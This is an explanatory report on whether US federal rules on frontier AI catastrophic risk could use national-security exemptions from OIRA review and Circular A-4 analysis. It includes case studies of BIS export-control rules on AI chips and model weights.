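# National Security Exemptions from OIRA Review as a Route for Frontier AI Rules

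## What do OIRA review and Circular A-4 require of a federal rule?

A U.S. federal agency normally cannot issue a major rule until the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, has reviewed the rule and an analysis of its costs and benefits. Some military and foreign-affairs rules are exempt from that review, and some security statutes also exempt rules from public comment and much of court review. Could the government use these exemptions for a rule on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and what would it give up by doing so?

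Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of systems a whole country depends on, for example if a model helped someone build a biological weapon.

An agency that wants to regulate must ordinarily submit to OIRA review, analyse costs and benefits, and take public comment. These requirements have different legal sources, so an agency can be free of one and still bound by another. OIRA review and most of the duty to analyse costs and benefits come from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The duty to take public comment comes from a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA).

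### From draft to publication

Suppose Congress has given an agency power over AI safety, and the agency wants to require developers to test every frontier model, before release, for its usefulness in making biological weapons. Agency staff draft the rule and explain why it is needed. The agency also sends OIRA a list of its planned actions and marks those it considers significant. Executive Order 12866 (White House, 1993) gives OIRA ten working days to mark others. OIRA can review only rules that it or the agency has marked, and it can waive review of those too.

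The current text of the order, the White House's *Regulatory Planning and Review* (2025), counts a rule as significant on any of four grounds. The first covers a rule that may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or may materially harm the economy, a sector of it, competition, jobs, public safety or state and local governments. The others cover rules that may conflict with another agency's actions, alter the budgetary impact of grants, fees and benefit programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues. A testing rule for AI models would almost certainly qualify on the last ground, whatever it cost. Clark (2025), as OIRA's acting administrator, expanded that ground in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, telling agencies to read it together with the "major questions doctrine", under which courts look for clear authority from Congress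 before they let an agency settle a matter of vast economic or political importance.

The analysis an agency must provide depends on the ground on which its rule is significant. For any significant rule, the agency must give OIRA the draft, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its potential costs and benefits. For a rule that is significant on the first ground, it must also submit a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the underlying estimates of costs and benefits, quantifies them as far as is feasible, and compares the rule with its alternatives.

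The dollar threshold in that first ground has changed twice in recent years. President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised it to $200 million in April 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which returned the threshold to $100 million. The same figure appears in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list of pending rules dated 19 July 2026. The exact number probably matters little for an AI rule. OIRA counts benefits as well as costs towards the threshold, so an agency claiming its rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe could well exceed it on benefits alone. A low-cost rule can also fall in this class if OIRA thinks it would materially damage competition.

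During review, OIRA sends the draft to other agencies and collects their objections. Clark's guidance directs all communication between agencies about the draft through OIRA, including comments from other White House offices. For a rule on biological weapons and AI, the departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and Health would all have reason to comment. OIRA has 90 days to complete its review. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent office, can extend this once by up to 30 days. The agency head can also ask for an extension, and the order sets no limit in days on its length. OIRA may clear the draft or return it with written reasons. If the agency and OIRA cannot agree, the president decides, or the vice president does at the president's request. The agency cannot publish the rule until OIRA clears it, waives review or lets the review period expire, unless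 a law requires earlier publication.

The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comment, a procedure known as notice and comment. The APA sets no minimum comment period, but Executive Order 12866 recommends at least 60 days in most cases. Anyone can comment, including AI developers, their critics and state governments. The agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant points, and it may change the rule as a result. OIRA then reviews the final version, and its time limit drops to 45 days if it has already reviewed the same information and nothing material has changed. When the agency publishes the final rule, it must release its analysis and identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion. OIRA keeps a public log of its meetings with outsiders about the rule.

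Someone harmed by the final rule can then sue. Under the APA, a court may set a rule aside if the agency lacked the power to make it, skipped a required procedure, or acted arbitrarily. Acting arbitrarily usually means that the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that its own evidence did not support.

Until 2025, independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not submit their rules to OIRA. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended review to them, exempting only the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy. Congress could therefore no longer keep an AI rule out of OIRA review simply by assigning it to an ordinary independent commission. Clark's guidance also applies the review to many guidance documents, wherever an agency publishes them.

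Executive Order 14192, published in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for elimination for each new one they issue. An agency writing its first AI rule might have trouble finding ten. According to Sidley's *President Trump's Executive Order Seeks to Reduce Federal Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, the order exempts rules related to the military, national security and foreign affairs, among others. Labeling an AI rule as related to national security could therefore exempt it from this requirement too, though this exemption is separate from the exclusion in Executive Order 12866.

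### What Circular A-4 asks for

Circular A-4, first issued in 2003, is OMB's guidance on how to write a regulatory impact analysis. The analysis begins with the need for the rule, and the agency usually has to name a market failure. For the testing rule, the obvious candidate is an externality. A developer that releases a dangerous model would bear only a small part of the resulting harm, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing it.

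The agency next sets a baseline, its best estimate of what the world would look like without the rule. This can make the rule's effect look much smaller. If the largest developers already test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, the agency may count only the benefits and costs of the tests that the rule adds or improves.

The agency then sets out alternatives, including doing nothing and weaker and stricter versions of the rule. It should also consider measures that give companies more discretion, such as requiring them to publish test results rather than run particular tests. It estimates the costs and benefits of each serious option against the baseline, in dollars if possible and otherwise in other units. Where no number is defensible, it describes them in words.

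Costs often come years before benefits, so the agency discounts future amounts to a present value. A benefit of B dollars that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate. Under the 2003 circular, the agency should report results at both 3% and 7%. Avoiding a $1 trillion loss thirty years from now is worth about $412 billion today at 3% and about $131 billion at 7%. Some people expect the danger from AI within five years, and the choice of rate matters much less over that period.

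Finally, the agency has to account for uncertainty. It should disclose its main assumptions and show how changing them would change the result. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, the 2003 text calls for a formal analysis that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes.

Agencies often fail to meet these requirements. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) drew on her forty years of writing and reviewing regulatory analyses and on OMB's annual reports to Congress. She found that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some do not quantify the benefits at all. She could not tell how much of this was due to missing data, lack of time, disagreement with the requirements or a wish to protect a policy that the administration favoured. Those rules went ahead anyway. An agency's failure to quantify the benefits of an AI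 rule would therefore not be unusual and would not by itself prevent publication, but it would give opponents inside the government an argument against the rule.

Some critics want to exempt whole classes of rules from the analysis OIRA requires. In November 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) relayed one such proposal from Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the analysis gives little useful guidance for tax and transfer rules.

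### Which version of the circular applies

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again after being replaced for a little over a year. OMB (2023) announced a revised circular that November, the first full revision in twenty years. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision set a default discount rate of 2%, recommended that agencies consider effects worldwide, and gave them a method for weighting benefits by recipients' income. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025, section 6(b)), and OMB did so in a memorandum of 12 February. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no later entry on Circular A-4. A March 2026 memorandum on the list updates the discount rates in Circular A-94, a related document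 that covers federal spending programmes.

The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires peer review of OMB's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, points out in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that OMB had not sought any for the switch nearly ten months after the order. Agencies have used the older text anyway. EDGI describes the Environmental Protection Agency telling staff to type the restored rates by hand into software that still defaulted to 2%.

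For a rule on catastrophic AI risk, the return to the 2003 version reduces the benefits an agency can easily claim. At the 2% rate, the same trillion-dollar loss thirty years away would be worth about $552 billion today, over four times its value at 7%. The 2003 text also tells agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report foreign effects separately, so deaths abroad in a worldwide disaster would be reported but left out of the main total. The 2023 version was not a settled expert view, though. Cordes (2026), one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, supported a revision in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* but thought the draft's 1.7% rate was too low. He suggested a main rate of about 3%, within a range running from 2% up to 4% or 5%, and he opposed folding income weights into a single total.

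### Presidential instructions and statutes

Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4 are instructions within the executive branch. Under Section 10, the order is meant only to improve the government's internal management and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. So a company cannot win a lawsuit by proving that an agency bypassed OIRA or used the wrong discount rate under the circular. An agency that disobeys answers to the president, who can excuse it or rewrite the order. Presidents have rewritten the order fairly often, for example by raising the threshold to $200 million and later reversing the change.

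Unlike the requirement for OIRA review, the APA is a statute, which courts enforce and no president can repeal by order. If an agency skips notice and comment without a valid exemption, a court may strike down the rule, even if OIRA cleared it.

Courts can still review an agency's analysis of costs under the statute that authorizes the rule. Clark's guidance cites *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, for a general default that rational regulation must take account of costs. This is a broad reading of the case, since the Court was interpreting one phrase in the Clean Air Act, which told the EPA to regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". But the decision does mean that an agency excused from OIRA review should not assume it may ignore costs, because that depends on the statute under which it acts.

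### Why a catastrophic AI risk is hard to analyse this way

The benefit is hard to estimate because the agency has to multiply the loss by the amount that the rule reduces its probability. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, so the agency can't work out a frequency from past cases, as it could for car crashes or refinery fires. Informed people disagree widely about the probability and about how far any one rule would lower it. Because the loss is so large, these disagreements determine whether the rule passes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a testing rule costs developers $200 million a year. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by one in 10,000, the expected benefit is $1 billion a year and the rule passes easily. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, the benefit is $10 million and the rule fails badly. These figures are invented, but an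 agency with real ones would have little evidence for choosing between two such estimates, while the companies could document their own costs in staff, computing time and delayed releases. The agency could instead calculate how much harm the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself (a break-even analysis), but someone would still have to judge whether the rule was likely to prevent that much. In the more favourable case, the rule also reaches the $1 billion mark at which the 2003 circular calls for formal probabilities of the outcomes, and the agency would have no past cases on which to base them.

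## Which rules does Executive Order 12866 leave out of review?

Section 3(d) of Executive Order 12866 defines a rule as an agency statement of general applicability and future effect that the agency intends to have the force of law. An agency hoping to avoid the order's review and analysis would look first to the four groups this definition leaves out: rules made through formal, trial-like hearings; some military and foreign-affairs rules; rules about an agency's own organization and staff; and any other category that the OIRA administrator exempts.

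### The military and foreign-affairs clause

In the current White House text, the clause exempts rules that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Procurement rules and rules on the "import or export of non-defense articles and services" stay under review even if they fit that description.

"Pertain to" requires only a loose connection, which helps an agency that wants to claim the exclusion. But the connection must be to a function of the United States, which most naturally means something the government itself does, such as running the armed forces or negotiating with other countries. A company that releases a product to American customers is not performing such a function, no matter how dangerous the product is.

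The clause does not mention national security. This matters for AI because many of the feared harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, are security problems that civilian agencies also handle. An agency could argue that defending the country against weapons of mass destruction is military work, so a rule that stops AI from helping to build them pertains to a military function. But the same reasoning would cover rules on laboratory safety or the sale of dangerous chemicals, leaving the clause with few limits.

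The export exception removes much of what "foreign affairs" might otherwise cover. The order does not define non-defence articles. The closest legal term is "defense articles", which the Arms Export Control Act uses for weapons and related items on the State Department's U.S. Munitions List. If the order follows that usage, non-defence articles include ordinary commercial technology and the civilian goods with military uses that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls.

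The APA's exemption from notice and comment is worded similarly to the order's exemption but has no export exception, so an agency may be able to skip public comment on an export rule and still have to send it to OIRA. As secretary of state, Rubio (2025) determined that all federal efforts to control the transfer of data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. He cited only the APA, so the determination does not change the export exception in Executive Order 12866. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, expect courts to reject the determination even for the APA.

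The clause is part of the order's definition of a rule, so none of the order applies to anything the clause covers. The agency does not have to send OIRA a draft or an analysis, or follow the order's general instruction to regulate only where benefits justify costs. Circular A-4 does not apply either, because it is guidance on the analysis the order requires. The statute that authorizes the rule may still require the agency to consider costs.

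### Who decides

The order has no separate procedure for claiming the exclusion. The agency makes the first judgment, since it draws up the list of planned actions that goes to OIRA. In the April 2025 guidance, Clark repeated the four exclusions word for word and added no test for when a rule pertains to a military or foreign affairs function, but he made clear that OIRA, not the agency, decides which actions are significant. OIRA can also turn away a draft that it decides was not appropriate for review, recording it as "improperly submitted".

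If OIRA thinks an agency has applied the exclusion too broadly, it can ask for the draft. If the agency head refuses, the president settles the agency's dispute with OMB under section 7. Only the OMB director, the head of the issuing agency, or the head of another agency with a significant interest can take such a dispute to the president. If the Commerce Department claimed the exclusion for an AI rule, the energy secretary could therefore take the dispute to the president, but an AI developer could not do so or ask a court to enforce the order.

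Independent commissions have faced the same question since 21 April 2025, their deadline to comply fully with Executive Order 14215. Before that, they did not need the military and foreign-affairs clause.

In practice, an agency can use the exclusion only if the White House accepts it. A White House that supports an AI rule also has simpler ways to avoid review that don't require calling the rule military. OIRA can waive review of a single rule, so the agency no longer has to submit the draft and its analysis. The order still applies to that rule, however, and the agency must still judge that its benefits justify its costs. Under section 3(d)(4), the OIRA administrator can exempt a whole category of rules from the order entirely. The administrator can also exempt an agency from all centralized review. In an emergency, the agency must still notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the usual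 steps as far as practicable.

Category exemptions are ordinary and need not involve security. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency routinely states in its rules on pesticide residues in food that OMB has exempted this category of rules from review.

Tax rules show how easily an exemption can change. The Treasury Department's *Tax Regulatory Process* lists a 1983 agreement with OMB on reviewing Treasury rules, made under an earlier executive order. Executive Order 12866 revoked all exemptions granted under that earlier order, but the Treasury and OIRA reaffirmed their agreement by letter in 1993. A 2018 agreement brought more tax rules into review, and a 2023 agreement took them out again. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2018 terms, and a new agreement followed that year. An exemption for frontier AI rules would be just as easy to grant and withdraw.

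### The wider exemption in the deregulation orders

Executive Order 14192, the deregulation order of 31 January 2025, has a broader exemption. It covers any rule that concerns a "military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs, or immigration-related function". The order lists national security separately from military functions, which suggests that the White House did not regard the two as the same, but this is only modest evidence of what "military" meant to a different president in 1993. The exemption also does not exclude export rules, so a rule on commercial technology sent abroad can qualify.

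The exemption frees a rule from the ten-for-one requirement and the order's other requirements, but it does not affect OIRA review. Without the exemption, the agency must also offset the new rule's costs by eliminating costs from old rules, and stay within a yearly cost allowance that the OMB director sets. It also needs the director's written approval to issue a rule that is not on the government's published agenda of planned rules.

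These requirements are especially awkward for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the accounting covers costs and cost savings but not benefits. A testing rule that costs developers $200 million a year would need the same offsets whether it prevented a pandemic or had no benefit.

The exemption is harder to qualify for than the order's wording suggests. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) sets two conditions for a national-security or homeland-security rule. The agency's benefit-cost analysis must show that improved security is the rule's expected primary direct benefit. For a rule with the force of law, OIRA and the agency must also agree that it qualifies for the APA's "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip notice and comment when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency that has spent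 a year drafting a testing rule, and could easily take comments on it, would struggle to meet the second condition.

An agency needs a cost-benefit analysis to obtain the national-security exemption, and the exemption does not excuse it from any other analysis. Clark also wrote that Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4 continue to apply in full. Agencies have to submit exemption requests to OIRA before they submit the rule, or before they publish it if it is not subject to review. If the request fails, an agency facing an emergency may get more time to find its ten repeals, but it will generally still have to find them.

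Clark's two conditions apply to national-security and homeland-security functions. He set no comparable test for military or foreign affairs functions, so an agency might do better to claim one of those. A rule that OIRA accepts as excluded from Executive Order 12866 would usually not need an exemption from the ten-for-one requirement, because Clark counts a rule towards that requirement only if it is significant under the order.

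Another deregulation order from February 2025, the White House's *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), exempts any action "related to" the same list of functions. It tells agencies to search their existing rules for ones to repeal or change, including rules that significantly and unjustifiably impede technological innovation. An AI rule that counted as a national-security action would be exempt from that search, though a later president could still repeal it through the ordinary process.

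### What the linked statutes still require

Four statutes add their own analysis, paperwork or reporting to rulemaking. An agency does not escape any of them merely by escaping OIRA review.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to analyse a rule's effects on small businesses and other small organizations. The act applies when the APA or another law requires the agency to publish a proposed rule, so it normally doesn't apply when the APA's military and foreign-affairs exemption removes that requirement. Losing this analysis may not matter much for frontier AI, because the largest developers are not small businesses. Even when the act applies, an agency head can skip the full analysis by certifying that the rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of small organizations.

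The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act directly exempts regulations that are necessary for national security. For other rules, it requires a written assessment of costs and benefits if the rule would cost state and local governments, or the private sector, $100 million or more in a year, adjusted for inflation since 1995. This requirement applies only if the agency publishes a proposed rule. The act does not cover independent commissions, and Clark confirmed that Executive Order 14215 did not change that. An agency could therefore use the national security exemption to avoid the assessment even if its rule did not fit the narrower wording of Executive Order 12866.

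The Paperwork Reduction Act has no general exemption for national security, though it does exempt intelligence activities, some communications-security work and investigations of particular people or companies. The act covers reporting, record-keeping and disclosure duties that an agency imposes on ten or more people or companies. The agency must normally publish two notices inviting comment and then get approval from OMB, where OIRA handles the request. In an emergency, OMB can approve a collection of information quickly, for up to 180 days. Unlike Executive Order 12866, the act gives companies a defence that courts will enforce, because the government cannot penalize a company for ignoring a request that lacks a valid OMB control number.

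The Congressional Review Act also applies to security rules. Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The agency must include any cost-benefit analysis it has done, but the act does not require one. OIRA decides whether the rule is "major", a class that roughly matches the most costly rules under Executive Order 12866. Major rules normally wait at least 60 days before taking effect. The president can lift that delay by issuing an executive order finding that the rule is necessary for national security. An agency can also avoid the delay if it has good cause to skip public comment. Congress can still pass a resolution overturning the rule, subject to the president's veto. If the resolution becomes law, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a later statute allows it.

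### Three imagined rules

Suppose the government is considering three rules on frontier AI. An export rule would bar developers from sending a frontier model's weights abroad without a licence. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it.) The testing rule introduced earlier would require biological-weapons checks before a model's release in the United States. An incident rule would require developers to tell an agency within three days if someone steals a model's weights, or if a model contributes to a serious attack or escapes its developer's control.

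The export rule has the clearest link to foreign affairs, since its purpose is to keep a technology from other countries, but the order's wording also most plainly brings it back into review. The weights of a general-purpose commercial model are probably a non-defence article, and a licensing rule for sending them abroad involves exports. It would be odd if the exception covered the export of a chip but not of the model that runs on it, though a developer's lawyer might argue that a file of numbers is not an "article". The weights would become defence articles if the State Department put them on the Munitions List, but that would bring a commercial product under arms-export law, a heavy burden to impose to avoid a review that OIRA could waive. Under Executive Order 14192, the same rule has a good claim to the foreign-affairs exemption, so it could go through OIRA review without needing ten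 repeals.

The testing rule does not fit the exclusion well. It governs what American companies sell to American customers, and its connection to the military is that the armed forces might one day have to deal with the consequences. Issuing it through the Defense Department would help only a little, because the exclusion depends on the function the rule concerns, not on who issues it. The government could instead require tests only for models it buys, but that would be a procurement regulation, which stays under review. The test itself is easier to develop without OIRA review. In the April guidance, Clark noted that the definition of an agency leaves out government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, including those doing national defence research. Such a laboratory could write the test without review, though a rule requiring developers to use it would still need review.

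In the incident rule, the duty to tell the Defense Department when a foreign government steals weights, so that the military can respond, has a plausible link to a military function, but the duty to report every serious accident to a civilian agency does not. Even if OIRA accepted the exclusion for the whole rule, the reports would still be a collection of information under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Limiting the rule to the handful of companies that build frontier models would probably not avoid the Act, since OMB's regulations treat any reporting duty in a rule of general applicability as reaching ten or more people. OIRA would therefore still have to approve the reporting requirement, and the public would normally have two chances to comment on it.

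## Do export-control rules on AI go through OIRA?

The major ones do, as the export exception in Executive Order 12866 suggests. Two of the most important export rules on AI chips, from January 2025 and January 2026, were significant under the order, and significant rules go to OIRA unless it waives review. However, BIS avoids public comment before a rule takes effect and publishes very little about costs and benefits.

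BIS acts mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It issues controls by amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the civilian goods, software and technology that need a licence, and the destinations and buyers for which they need one.

### BIS's account of its own rules

BIS usually ends a rule with a few numbered paragraphs headed "Rulemaking Requirements", where it states how it has dealt with each order and statute on rulemaking. A recent example is in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased licensing for sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, if the exporter meets certain conditions. For example, shipments of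 a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's performance.

BIS called this rule significant under Executive Order 12866. It claimed an exemption from Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order, saying the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". It cited ECRA to justify skipping a proposed rule, public participation and the usual delay before a rule takes effect. BIS also said the Regulatory Flexibility Act did not apply because no law required a proposed rule, so it did not analyze the effects on small businesses.

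BIS estimated only the paperwork burden. It expected 100 more licence applications a year and put the extra work at 28.3 hours. That seems inconsistent with its own estimate of 29.7 minutes per application, which would come to about 50 hours. BIS did not estimate the sales that American chipmakers would gain, or the harm that might follow if the chips helped China's armed forces.

Some BIS rules do not reach OIRA because they do not count as significant. BIS's *Controls on Exports and Reexports of Water Cannon Systems* (2020) required licences for riot-control water cannon, partly to keep them from the Hong Kong police. BIS reported that the rule was not designated "significant" under Executive Order 12866. For Executive Order 13771, which required agencies to find two rules to repeal for each new one, BIS claimed that the rule concerned a "military and foreign affairs function", because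 protecting human rights is a foreign affairs matter. It made no such claim under Executive Order 12866, where the exception for exports would have defeated it.

The table compares these two rules with two others. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set out a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and BIS (2025) marked it as significant in the Federal Register. A second BIS rule from October 2020 covers how the government gives classified evidence to courts in export-control cases.

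| Rule | Significant, so due at OIRA? | Full regulatory impact analysis? | Comment before it took effect? | Exemption from prior comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water cannon (October 2020) | No | No | No | ECRA |
| Classified evidence (October 2020) | No | No | No | APA good cause |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Yes | None in the public docket | No, but before companies had to comply | ECRA |
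| H200 chips to China (January 2026) | Yes | No, only paperwork hours | No | ECRA |

### ECRA's exemption from the APA

BIS can skip public comment because section 1762 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts actions under the act from the APA's rulemaking requirements. This exemption is much safer than the APA's own exemption for military and foreign-affairs functions, because BIS has to show only that it is acting under ECRA, not that its rule involves such a function, which a court may dispute. BIS therefore does not need Rubio's broad determination about transfers across the border. The same section also limits court review of BIS's actions.

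ECRA's exemption covers only rules issued under ECRA. For the rule on classified evidence, BIS took its legal authority from an executive order on classified information and invoked the APA's good-cause exception instead of ECRA. An agency writing a domestic testing rule for AI under some other law could not use ECRA's exemption, even if that agency were BIS. Even under ECRA, the government must allow a period for notice and comment when it identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that need new controls, though BIS can often avoid that process by using its general power to add items to the control list.

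Section 1762 does not touch the president's instructions on OIRA review, so an export rule that skips public comment may still need OIRA's clearance.

BIS often issues interim final rules, which take effect at once and which it may later revise in response to comments. It did this for its first major controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, again a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and in 2024 when it added controls on chip-making equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips use. The H200 rule was a plain final rule, as was BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which gave chip designers about eight more months to apply for approved status. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without issuing a rule.

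### Why a reviewed rule can carry so little analysis

A significant rule needs a full regulatory impact analysis only if it meets the economic test in Executive Order 12866. The government's agenda of planned rules labels the rest "Other Significant". BIS used that label in spring 2025 when it listed its plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.

The label can be hard to believe for a rule about AI chips. BIS did not say which ground made the H200 rule significant. If an H200 sells for about $30,000, sales of some 3,300 chips a year would reach the $100 million threshold. BIS could answer that the rule only changes how it considers applications and has no economic effect until it grants a licence, but it could use the same argument to avoid full analysis of nearly every licensing rule. A light analysis is easier to justify for the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had already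 stopped enforcing that rule, so repealing it would change little against a baseline of non-enforcement.

BIS also avoids any cost assessment under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act by not publishing a proposed rule. The Paperwork Reduction Act still applies, so a rule on one of the world's most valuable products can include a precise estimate of its paperwork burden without addressing its effects on sales or security.

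BIS faces little outside pressure to do more, since ECRA blocks much of the usual court challenge that an agency acted arbitrarily. OIRA could require more, but the H200 rule suggests that it does not always do so. In the published rule, BIS met neither of Clark's two conditions for the national-security exemption from the ten-for-one order. It asserted the security benefit in one sentence, without a benefit-cost analysis, and relied on ECRA instead of good cause. Either BIS gave OIRA an analysis that it did not publish, or OIRA did not hold BIS to the guidance.

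OIRA review is still useful when the analysis is thin, because it lets other departments object to a draft. This may well be its main use in export control, since the departments of State, Defense and Energy all have an interest in what leaves the country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Despite the timing, the law firm Gibson Dunn's analysis, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), said the rule came out of a broad interagency process.

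The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted destinations and buyers. Gayed (2026) describes three tiers of countries in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. A small group of close allies had largely free access, China and other embargoed countries remained barred, and more than 120 countries in between faced national caps on computing power.

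The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) notes that the rule also contained the first US export controls on AI models. These controls applied to the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States. BIS had thus already issued something close to the imagined export rule on model weights, and had issued it as a significant rule under Executive Order 12866, without claiming the order's exclusion.

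BIS justified the controls partly by citing assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. As an example, BIS described a model trained on chemical or biological data that would give amateurs protocols and help with troubleshooting. It also expected the same models to bring large economic and social benefits when approved users worked with them under secure conditions. A regulatory impact analysis of a frontier AI rule would have to weigh these harms against these benefits.

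BIS does not appear to have published a regulatory impact analysis for its rule on worldwide sales of AI chips. Agencies normally post a separate analysis in the public docket, but by mid-May 2025 the docket contained 67 comments and no supporting documents. The rule would surely have passed the $200 million threshold then in force.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, before anyone could comment formally, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) adds that certain security duties for approved data-centre operators would not start until January 2026. BIS explained the delay by citing ECRA's requirement for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules and its own wish to give companies time to study the rule and comment. The comment period also ran to 15 May, which gave the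 public four months, twice the 60 days that Executive Order 12866 recommends for a proposed rule. But under ECRA, BIS had no duty to answer the comments before companies had to comply.

Although there was no formal proposal, many American technology companies warned before the rule's publication that it would disrupt and harm their business, according to the National Law Review. Large companies can usually learn of a coming export rule and lobby against it. A formal comment period matters more to those without such access, including small companies, academic researchers and AI safety groups.

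### From announced rescission to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration dropped the rule. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS promised to publish a notice rescinding the rule, told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and said it would issue a replacement "in the future". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that governments of US partners and allies had protested along with the industry.

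BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. Until then the text stayed in the EAR, and companies had to rely on the government's promise not to enforce it.

This caused confusion because the AI Diffusion Rule had been built on top of earlier controls. One of these, from November 2023, required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS did not confirm that this requirement still applied until 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define the term.

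BIS could have withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule in a more orderly way. In November 2025 it suspended a different rule, which extended export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, by publishing a final rule with a fixed term, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Exporters could read in the Federal Register what applied to them. ECRA's exemption would have let BIS repeal the AI Diffusion Rule just as quickly in May 2025, without first proposing the repeal. BIS seems to have waited because it wanted to publish a replacement at the same time.

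The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 described that replacement as a single interim final rule that would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and set up a "new, streamlined framework" for spreading American technology abroad. OIRA received a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had to send the draft to OIRA even though it would have loosened export controls and carried out a plan the president had adopted.

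BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule nine months later through an action separate from that draft, with its own identification number. Most of that action consisted of new restrictions.

### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries because they cannot buy the chips themselves. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second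 requirement if the exporter files reports.

The rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Commerce cited ECRA to justify skipping prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Since the much narrower H200 rule counted as significant, this one very probably did too. But OIRA could hardly have been an independent check on it. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is itself part of the White House.

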